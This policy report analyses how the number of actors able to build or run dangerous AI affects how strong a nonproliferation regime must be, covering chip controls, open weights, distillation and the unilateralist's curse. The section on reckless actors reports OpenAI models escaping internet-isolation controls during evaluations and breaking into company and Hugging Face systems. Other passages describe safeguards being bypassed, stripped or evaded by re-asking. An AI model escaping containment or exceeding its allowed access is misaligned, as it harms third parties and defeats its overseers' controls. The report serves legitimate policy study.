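# How the Number of Capable Actors Determines the Strength an AI Nonproliferation Regime Needs

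## What an AI nonproliferation regime is and why numbers matter

An AI nonproliferation regime is the body of laws, treaties, technical controls and enforcement that limits who can obtain a dangerous AI capability. The term comes from nuclear policy, where states try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons through a regime made up of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), export controls, and the domestic laws that implement them. AI has no such regime, only American export rules, the policies of individual companies, many proposals, and a US–China dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that the dialogue has no means of enforcement or verification.

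How strong a regime must be depends on how many actors can build or run dangerous AI systems, and on what those actors are like. If five companies can each build a system that could help someone kill millions of people, and government monitors work in all of their offices, dangerous attempts would be rare. A regime that misses one attempt in a hundred may then hold for a long time. If ten thousand groups each run such a system on their own machines, there might be a hundred attempts within a few years, and the same regime would on average miss one of them.

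More groups make more attempts, so the regime must stop a larger fraction of them just to keep the danger from rising. More groups are also harder to watch, so the same staff and budget will probably stop a smaller fraction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this second effect, arguing that controlling which systems developers build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The paper gives this as one reason for societies to prepare for the spread as well as resist it.

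The present matches neither of these worlds. Even the few leading companies do not work under monitors like those in the example. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article on the US–China channel, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, though some states have passed reporting laws.

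### The nuclear precedent

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the nuclear nonproliferation regime much of the credit. The physics of the weapons also helped limit their spread. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a bottleneck that is hard to get around. Even with that advantage, they add, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

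The nuclear nonproliferation regime, which people most often hold up as a model, is under strain even though it had few states to restrain, a physical chokepoint and half a century to mature. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to force Tehran to bargain away its programme, have not so far succeeded. It also reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without a consensus document.

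The NPT binds states, so keeping weapons from terrorists and smugglers requires other instruments. The main one is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which, as NTI's *Other cooperative activities* explains, requires governments to criminalize the spread of weapons of mass destruction and run effective export controls. In the Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors*, Zheng Lefeng argues that the nuclear system kept terrorists out indirectly: controls on materials made acquisition hard, governments took on the duty of policing firms and individuals on their own territory, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that this approach transfers to AI, where the entry threshold is low, most uses are commercial, and models and computing power are in private hands, often out of any government's sight. The shared norm might transfer, but controls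 on materials are harder to adapt because it is not obvious what AI's equivalent of nuclear material is.

### What a regime could restrict

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems. In an interview with CyberScoop, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security describes a similar system that would track chips, license data centres, and monitor who trains very capable models. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful work, much as the NPT offers its members help with civilian nuclear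 power.

A regime could also restrict model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule against transferring the weights of advanced closed models to actors it did not trust. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made clear that developers remained free to publish open weights, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. The rule therefore did not restrict an equally capable model if its developer chose to publish the weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

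Research knowledge is harder to contain because the core techniques for building AI systems are already public. The American attempt to control encryption software is also discouraging. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts, and court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether advocates of AI nonproliferation would go as far as limiting the movement of researchers between countries.

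The last candidate is access to hosted models, which a company keeps on its own servers and lets customers use over the internet. The company can refuse requests, record them and close accounts, even after a customer has started using the model. But access is cheap (Chan says a few hundred dollars buys the use of a frontier model), and a customer whom one company turns away can go to another. Chan wants the United States and China to agree on common limits for what models will help with, because otherwise malicious users will look for the least restrictive system in either country.

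### What "strength" means

Regime strength, written *d*, is the probability that the regime stops a given dangerous attempt before it succeeds. If *d* is 0.99, one attempt in a hundred gets through. A stopped attempt counts the same whether the regime denied someone the chips, caught a theft of weights or arrested a plotter a week before the attack. *d* does not measure what the regime costs or how far it reaches into people's lives. Those matter a great deal, but they are separate from strength, since a regime can be burdensome and still weak.

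From October 2023 the US government barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they could apparently rent time on those same chips in data centres in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers. Exporters had to comply with the control, but it had almost no strength against a company content to rent.

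In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule to close the gap. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another listed country access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch estimates that this amount is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. It is more intrusive than the 2023 rule and probably stronger, but how much stronger depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how easily a company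 can hide its ownership or split its rentals among unconnected data centres.

A regime's strength also depends on what it is trying to control. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target means following or limiting whoever is training the most advanced models at any given time. That training takes vast computing clusters, so chip controls can have an effect. A fixed-capability target means permanently keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, out of the wrong hands. The cost of reproducing an ability falls steeply once someone has achieved it. Often, within a couple of years, what took a world-class cluster can be done on a laptop's gaming chip. Toner writes that export controls are no use against someone stacking eight chips in a basement.

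To show where this leads, she imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors would watch a few large facilities. In the end they would scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Such a regime, she says, would grow "more and more invasive—and less and less effective".

A single figure for *d* is therefore an average over the attempts that people actually make. It can fall while the law stays the same, because cheap attempts that the law was not designed to catch become more common. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which falling costs enlarge the pool of actors and can push the burden of enforcement past what a regime can sustain.

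### Three routes from numbers to danger

A larger number of capable actors creates danger in three ways. A well-meaning actor can misjudge the risk of what it is doing and go ahead. A malicious actor can set out to cause mass harm and succeed. Competitors can cut back on safety because each fears that the others will develop the technology first.

Public arguments for AI nonproliferation tend to be unclear about its purpose and how long it should last. Toner finds that many people who defend it as a way to stop terrorists worry at least as much, when she presses them, about AI systems escaping human control. They also want a delay of a year or two, though their words suggested a permanent ban. As a result, listeners think they are asking for something far more invasive than they intend.

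The risk of misjudgment depends on the number of well-meaning actors who can each take a risky step without anyone else's consent. Ten laboratories that can each release a model alone create ten chances for error, whereas ten that must agree before any release make a single decision. Threats of punishment do little to prevent such errors because the actor believes the step is safe. Shared evidence helps, as do rules that require several parties to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt because current training methods seem highly prone to producing systems whose aims do not match humanity's interests. If that is right, even a careful developer could cause a catastrophe, so good intentions would not justify an exemption.

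Deliberate harm depends on how many malicious actors have the capability, and the remedies are to deny them access, detect them early and make their targets harder to hurt. Persuasion and better evidence about risk do not help against people who intend harm. Openness may even do damage, because a detailed account of what a model could do to a water system helps a careful laboratory see the danger but also shows an attacker how to cause it.

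Racing depends on the number of developers close enough to the front to compete for first place, which may be a handful even if ten thousand groups can run last year's model. The remedy is an agreement that each competitor can trust the others to keep, and hunting for terrorists does not help secure one. Some controls could make the racing worse. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, argues that China will answer American restrictions by building up its own capacity, that Washington may read this as a new threat, and that more restrictions will follow. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible enough that anyone who defends chip controls as a safeguard against misuse ought to weigh that risk.

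### Who the actors are: N and m

Two quantities describe the threat a regime faces. *N* is the number of capable actors, meaning states, firms, groups or people able to build, copy or run an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. The bad-actor share, *m*, is the fraction of them who are malicious or reckless. When there are very few actors, *m* is instead the probability that any given one is bad, because a share such as one in a thousand can't be a literal fraction of five companies.

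Three kinds of dangerous actor need separate names.

- A mistaken actor means well and gets the risk wrong. A university team tests a biology model, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights, and the tests have missed something.
- A reckless actor does not want to hurt anyone but knowingly accepts a risk to others that most people would refuse. The head of a start-up hears from her own engineers that there is a one-in-fifty chance of the new system causing a disaster, and launches it anyway because the company will run out of money in the spring.
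- A malicious actor intends mass harm. A member of a violent sect downloads a model to help him make and spread a pathogen.

*m* excludes mistaken actors, such as the university team, because good evidence delivered in time would stop them. It would not stop the start-up, whose head already has the evidence, or the sect. Lawsuits, prison or the loss of a licence can frighten the head of a company, but mostly not a person who is ready to die for the cause. *m* counts both kinds of actor together for convenience, but they have to be separated again in any argument about deterrence.

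Outsiders can find it hard to tell a mistake from recklessness. OpenAI disclosed that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its models got around the controls meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not set out to attack anyone. Whether it made an honest misjudgment or accepted a risk that most people would have refused depends on what its staff knew beforehand and how much risk most people would tolerate. Reasonable observers could disagree about both.

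The strength a regime needs depends on both the number of capable actors and the share of them who are malicious or reckless. Suppose that share is one in a thousand. Among ten thousand groups, about ten would be malicious or reckless, and the regime would have to stop every one of them, perhaps repeatedly. Among five companies, the chance that any is malicious or reckless is about one in two hundred. If anything, this understates the difference, because the share is probably higher among the ten thousand groups. Large companies have investors, lawyers and thousands of employees, some of whom would object to a plan for mass murder, while a person who downloads a file at home has none of these.

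Governments cannot observe *m* directly, so they use proxies. American chip rules, for example, classify companies by the country where their parent firm is headquartered. This covers many firms that intend no harm and does nothing about malicious groups in the United States.

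## Counting the actors able to build dangerous AI

*N*, the number of capable actors, depends on which capability is in question and how an actor could get it. A company that wants to match the best system in the world has to spend billions of dollars, while a student who would settle for something close to last spring's best can probably download it. Both are capable actors if last spring's system was already dangerous, but otherwise only the company is.

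An actor can become capable in six ways. It can train a frontier model, or wait and train an equally good one later for less money. It can distil a model that a company hosts, by sending it many questions and training a copy on the answers. It can steal a model's weights, download weights that a developer has published, or rent access to a hosted model. By mid-2025 about a dozen organisations had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, the OpenAI system that led the field in 2023. The number of actors able to download and run a capable model is probably larger by several orders of magnitude.

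### Training a frontier model

The dozen comes from a June 2025 list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. The list has 33 models probably trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computing work), roughly GPT-4's scale. Seven of the 12 developers are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), and the other two are France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco.

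The true number could be a little higher, because Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes fall below the line but cannot rule out. It could also be lower, because Aramco's model clears the line by only about 10% and Epoch's estimates can be off by much more than that. Many developers publish little about their training, so Epoch often infers the computing work from a model's scores on benchmark tests. When it tried this method on models whose real figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

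Fewer than a dozen actors can probably build frontier models today. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of the most advanced models in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, with spending growing 2.4 times a year, and Epoch has projected that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies spend far more than the cost of one run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers, but a newcomer would still need billions to keep up, as well as the chips. Epoch estimates that the Inner Mongolia data centre of Huawei, one of China's largest technology companies, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

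A dozen is far too low a count, however, of the actors able to build a model as capable as GPT-4. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-4's figure. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 126 for GPT-4. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has beaten GPT-4 with even less computing. Neither company is among the twelve, and both publish their models' weights.

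Many more developers pass lower thresholds. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that probably qualified. In a later forecast, Epoch AI warned that any rule based on a computing threshold would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the number of covered models small, but the rule would then stop covering the models that prompted it, which would be just as dangerous as before.

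### Catching up later for less money

A latecomer needs less computing power than the pioneer because algorithms and training data improve, and it pays less for that power because chips get cheaper. How fast the cost falls is in dispute.

Several estimates suggest that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) found roughly that rate between 2012 and 2023, looking mainly at pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch estimate that the requirement halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and a guess of about four by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

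*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how the cost of running a model changes over time. The price of reaching a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. For open models alone, after adjusting for falling hardware prices, it fell by a factor of about three each year. The five-to-tenfold figure matters for anyone who runs a model without having trained it.

Estimates like these can't rely on a single benchmark to show a long trend, because a very good model and an extremely good one will both score 100%, as Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. The paper, by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, addresses this by placing many tests and models on one scale. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

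*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives a much higher figure. It fits a line through the models that used the least computing for their level of performance between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the computing needed to catch up fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate includes the later stages of training. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter found a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times plausible, or slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought it overstated progress in the underlying algorithms.

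That objection matters less for nonproliferation than for the history of computer science, because a regime has to worry about what a follower can achieve, and a follower who benefits from the leaders' published methods and better data is just as dangerous as one who made the advances independently. But the source of the gains affects what a regime could do about them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms. If some of that data consists of answers from the leading models, restricting distillation might slow the followers down. The article also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind the estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

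Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, it will cost $1 billion / *r*ᵗ. The table shows results for three values of *r*, which are the common estimate of 3, a middle case of 6, and the bottom of MIRI's range.

| Years from now | Falling 3× a year | Falling 6× a year | Falling 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
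| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million | $63 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million | $3.9 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million | $244,000 |
| 4 | $12 million | $770,000 | $15,000 |

The last column is hard to believe by its final row, and MIRI's upper figure of 60 would bring the cost below $100. A rate measured over two years may not hold for four, and a developer still has to pay staff and gather data however much the algorithms improve. But cheaper chips would lower the cost, and most of the estimates leave this out because they measure only the amount of computing needed. Even so, the choice among these rates mostly affects how long the delay lasts. A group with $1 million to spend would have to wait a little over six years at 3×, just under four at 6× and about two and a half at 16×.

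The fall in price changes both the number and the kinds of actors in the pool. At $1 billion, the candidates are wealthy states and the largest technology companies. At $12 million, they include start-ups, research universities, the security services of poor countries and the richer criminal gangs. Below $1 million, a few people with one wealthy backer could afford it.

Raising a billion dollars to build an AI system is a kind of vetting. The company has to buy its chips from a handful of suppliers that governments watch, and it ends up with a valuable business that a disaster would destroy. A group that needs only $770,000 may have nothing that a regulator could take away. Most groups that enter once costs fall will be harmless, but nobody will have looked closely at the dangerous ones.

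### Distilling or stealing a model

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025 with reasoning abilities close to those of OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. R1 seemed to show how far costs had fallen, but American companies later alleged that DeepSeek had help. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and collected its models' answers. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

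*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. The developer can collect the stronger model's answers or step-by-step reasoning as training material, use the stronger model to remove errors from its data, or have it grade its own model's attempts at hard problems.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 on worked examples totaling 6.4 billion tokens. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, so the comparison is limited evidence about DeepSeek.

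Nobody outside these companies can say how much capability they gained from distillation. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which fits distillation, but CNAS concedes that it fits equally well with companies concentrating on skills they can sell. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has also accused Moonshot. The companies making such accusations compete with those they accuse, so their claims should be treated with some caution.

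Public reports identify three companies that have distilled on an industrial scale. That is a minimum for *N*, because a customer can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and each host sees only its own part of the traffic. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, other Chinese developers can distil freely from that model. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safeguards while preserving much of its ability, so the copies may be more dangerous than the originals in that respect.

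Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself rather than an imitation. According to CNAS, American companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes to catch disloyal insiders to prevent such theft. The effect on *N* depends almost entirely on what the thief does next. An intelligence service that keeps a stolen model secret adds one capable actor, but one that loses control of the file could add thousands.

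### Downloading open weights

The further open models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, the longer an ability takes to spread through open weights. In October 2025 Epoch estimated the average lag at about three months. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed by four months, or eight points on its index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

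The lag in cyberattack skills looks somewhat longer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. The open model GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

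Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The narrower gap that AISI measured may therefore not have lasted, though AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

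All of these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot prepare for and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the general lag would be closer to eight months than four, a small difference for a regime that has to last for decades.

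Price does little to limit who can run these models. AISI's standard attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was also less capable. The largest open models still need more hardware than most people own, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

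AISI notes that users of an open model can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. The safeguards hardly mattered in its own tests, because when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who says hackers on Russian-language forums are already discussing how easy it is to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Those forums are a small part of the model's audience, and a regime that limited only training would never have reached them.

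### Renting access

The number of accounts on a company's hosted model is a poor guide to *N*. In one respect it is too high, because the company's filters keep ordinary customers from using all of the model's capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. For those abilities, the right count is the number of registered organisations plus the number of others who can get past the filters.

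It is also hard to tell from accounts who is behind them. One network that Anthropic uncovered ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated requests. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The network belonged to a commercial service working for well-funded companies. A lone attacker could not build such a network but might be able to pay for access to it.

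People can also rent computers rather than a model. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them on a rented server never goes through the AI developer's customer checks, and the cloud company that owns the server may not know what it is being used for.

### A separate count for each capability

The number of actors able to build dangerous AI depends on which danger is meant. For cyberattacks, one test is "The Last Ones", a simulated network from UK AISI in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. This would take a human expert around 20 hours. Four closed models had completed it by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release as open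 weights that month, completed it in one attempt out of ten. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

The joint assessment also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The leading closed models achieved it on 20 of 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. So in the summer of 2026, the group of actors who could sometimes automate an attack on a small, weakly defended company network was growing to include everyone with the means to run Kimi K3. Only the leading companies and those they gave access to their models could use AI to hijack Chrome this way.

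Such a count can change within a year. CyScenarioBench is the security company Irregular's own set of long simulated attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

If open models always trail closed ones by four to seven months, the closed companies always look equally far ahead, which can hide this growth. For what Toner calls a fixed-capability target, though, the lag only determines how long others take to reach it. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level in January, an open one would reach it between May and August, and a model that runs on a good home computer might do so by about the following January.

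This timetable is projected from past lags and could be wrong. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Developers may also stop publishing weights, or publish them later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners tested the model. One company can therefore determine *N* by deciding, without anyone else's consent, whether and when to publish weights.

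The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also shift when the targets change. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Each attack stops working on users who install the update, so the number of actors able to carry it out can fall as well as rise. The knowledge needed to make a pathogen doesn't expire in the same way, so *N* will mostly go up for that kind of capability unless vaccines or other defences catch up.

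## The unilateralist's curse among well-meaning actors

A large pool of capable actors is dangerous even if every one of them is careful and well-meaning. If any one of them can take a risky step alone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic one approves, no matter how many others think it is a terrible idea.

Three Oxford researchers named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), and published a revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of their examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead alone. Global temperatures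 fall by almost a degree.

The spread of wild rabbits in Australia is a real case. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

Suppose that *N* actors can each carry out some initiative alone. Its true value to everyone, *V\**, may be positive or negative, and nobody can observe it. Each actor has only an estimate, *V\** + *e*, where *e* is a random error that differs between actors, and goes ahead if that estimate is above zero.

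When *V\** is negative, an actor goes wrong only if its error is big enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the probability of that *p*. All *N* actors get it right with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If an initiative has *V\** = −1 and actors' errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 50% with four equally careful actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. The table gives this probability for worse initiatives and larger groups.

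| Number of actors | *V\** = −1 | *V\** = −2 | *V\** = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 74% |

An initiative with *V\** = −3 is such a bad idea that only about one actor in 740 would misjudge it. A dozen companies would almost certainly all leave it alone, but among a thousand equally sensible groups, at least one would probably pursue it. Probably well over a thousand groups can download a capable model.

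Bostrom and colleagues prove that *P* approaches 1 as *N* grows, unless errors cannot exceed some limit and the initiative is worse than that limit. They see no matching problem for good initiatives. If *V\** = +1, a group of five misses out only if all five actors are too pessimistic to act, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

Each actor's chance of wrongly going ahead depends on how bad the initiative is compared with the size of people's errors, so better evidence about risk can offset a larger group. At *V\** = −1, with errors of the size assumed above, there is an even chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead. If better testing cut the errors in half, it would take about 30 actors to reach an even chance, and if it cut them to a third, it would take more than 500. That is a lot of protection when there are tens of actors, but not enough when there are thousands,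 unless the evidence keeps improving.

The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several firms bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them. The firm with the highest estimate wins, and it tends to pay too much because its estimate is probably too high. With errors of the size used above, the highest of five estimates is too high by 1.16 on average, and the highest of 100 is too high by 2.51. But a firm that overpays loses only its own money and can learn to bid lower. In the unilateralist's case, everyone bears the loss, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

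The curse contrasts with the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. He showed that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Both results can hold for the same people. The average of 100 estimates typically misses the truth by only 0.1 standard deviations, while the highest overshoots by 2.51. A larger group collectively has better information but still makes worse decisions if any member can act alone.

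### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good who knows that others could take the same step should become less willing to take it alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards action.

Pooling information works best. If the five actors average their estimates before deciding on an initiative with *V\** = −1, the chance that they wrongly go ahead falls from 58% to 1.3%. A majority vote lowers it to 3% and requires only a yes or no from each actor. Even letting the tallest actor decide for everyone would lower it to 16%, the rate for a single actor, though Bostrom and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to adopt this rule.

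Pooling evidence is often impractical. The actors may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after seeing the same facts. When the dispute is about whether to publish something dangerous, sharing the evidence can amount to publishing it.

Actors who cannot confer can still require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before going ahead. Each can assume that its own estimate is the highest in the group and go ahead only if the initiative would still have positive value on that assumption. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which good and bad initiatives are equally common. The threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for each of two actors, and 1 for each of four.

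Their threshold balances the harm prevented against the good initiatives lost. A government worried about one disaster might prefer to cap its probability. To keep the group's error rate at 5% when *V\** = −1, a lone actor needs a threshold of 0.64, each of five actors needs 1.32, and each of 100 needs 2.28. The threshold rises slowly with the number of actors, reaching 3.41 for 10,000.

The higher threshold also has little downside in this model. If an initiative is good, with *V\** = +1, a lone actor with a threshold of 0.64 goes ahead 64% of the time. At least one of five actors with a threshold of 1.32 goes ahead about 90% of the time, because there are five chances for someone to get a favourable enough estimate.

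But the method works only if every actor uses it. If one actor in the hundred ignores the threshold and goes ahead on any positive estimate, the group's error rate rises from 5% to 20%. If ten ignore it, the rate is 83%. The actors also need a fair idea of how many others there are. If everyone assumes a group of 100 when there are 1,000, the error rate is 40%. Because *N* is so hard to count for AI, overestimating it is much safer than underestimating it.

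The simplest remedy is to follow suitable rules where they exist, and where they don't, the actors can create some. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information prone to misuse.

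National laws help less when an initiative's effects cross borders. The country that views the initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it, so the curse reappears among governments.

### Building a dangerous system

The closest historical parallel to building dangerous AI may be the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, which Bostrom and colleagues describe. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He assumed that other scientists were reaching the same conclusion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat meant well throughout, and he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood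 that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

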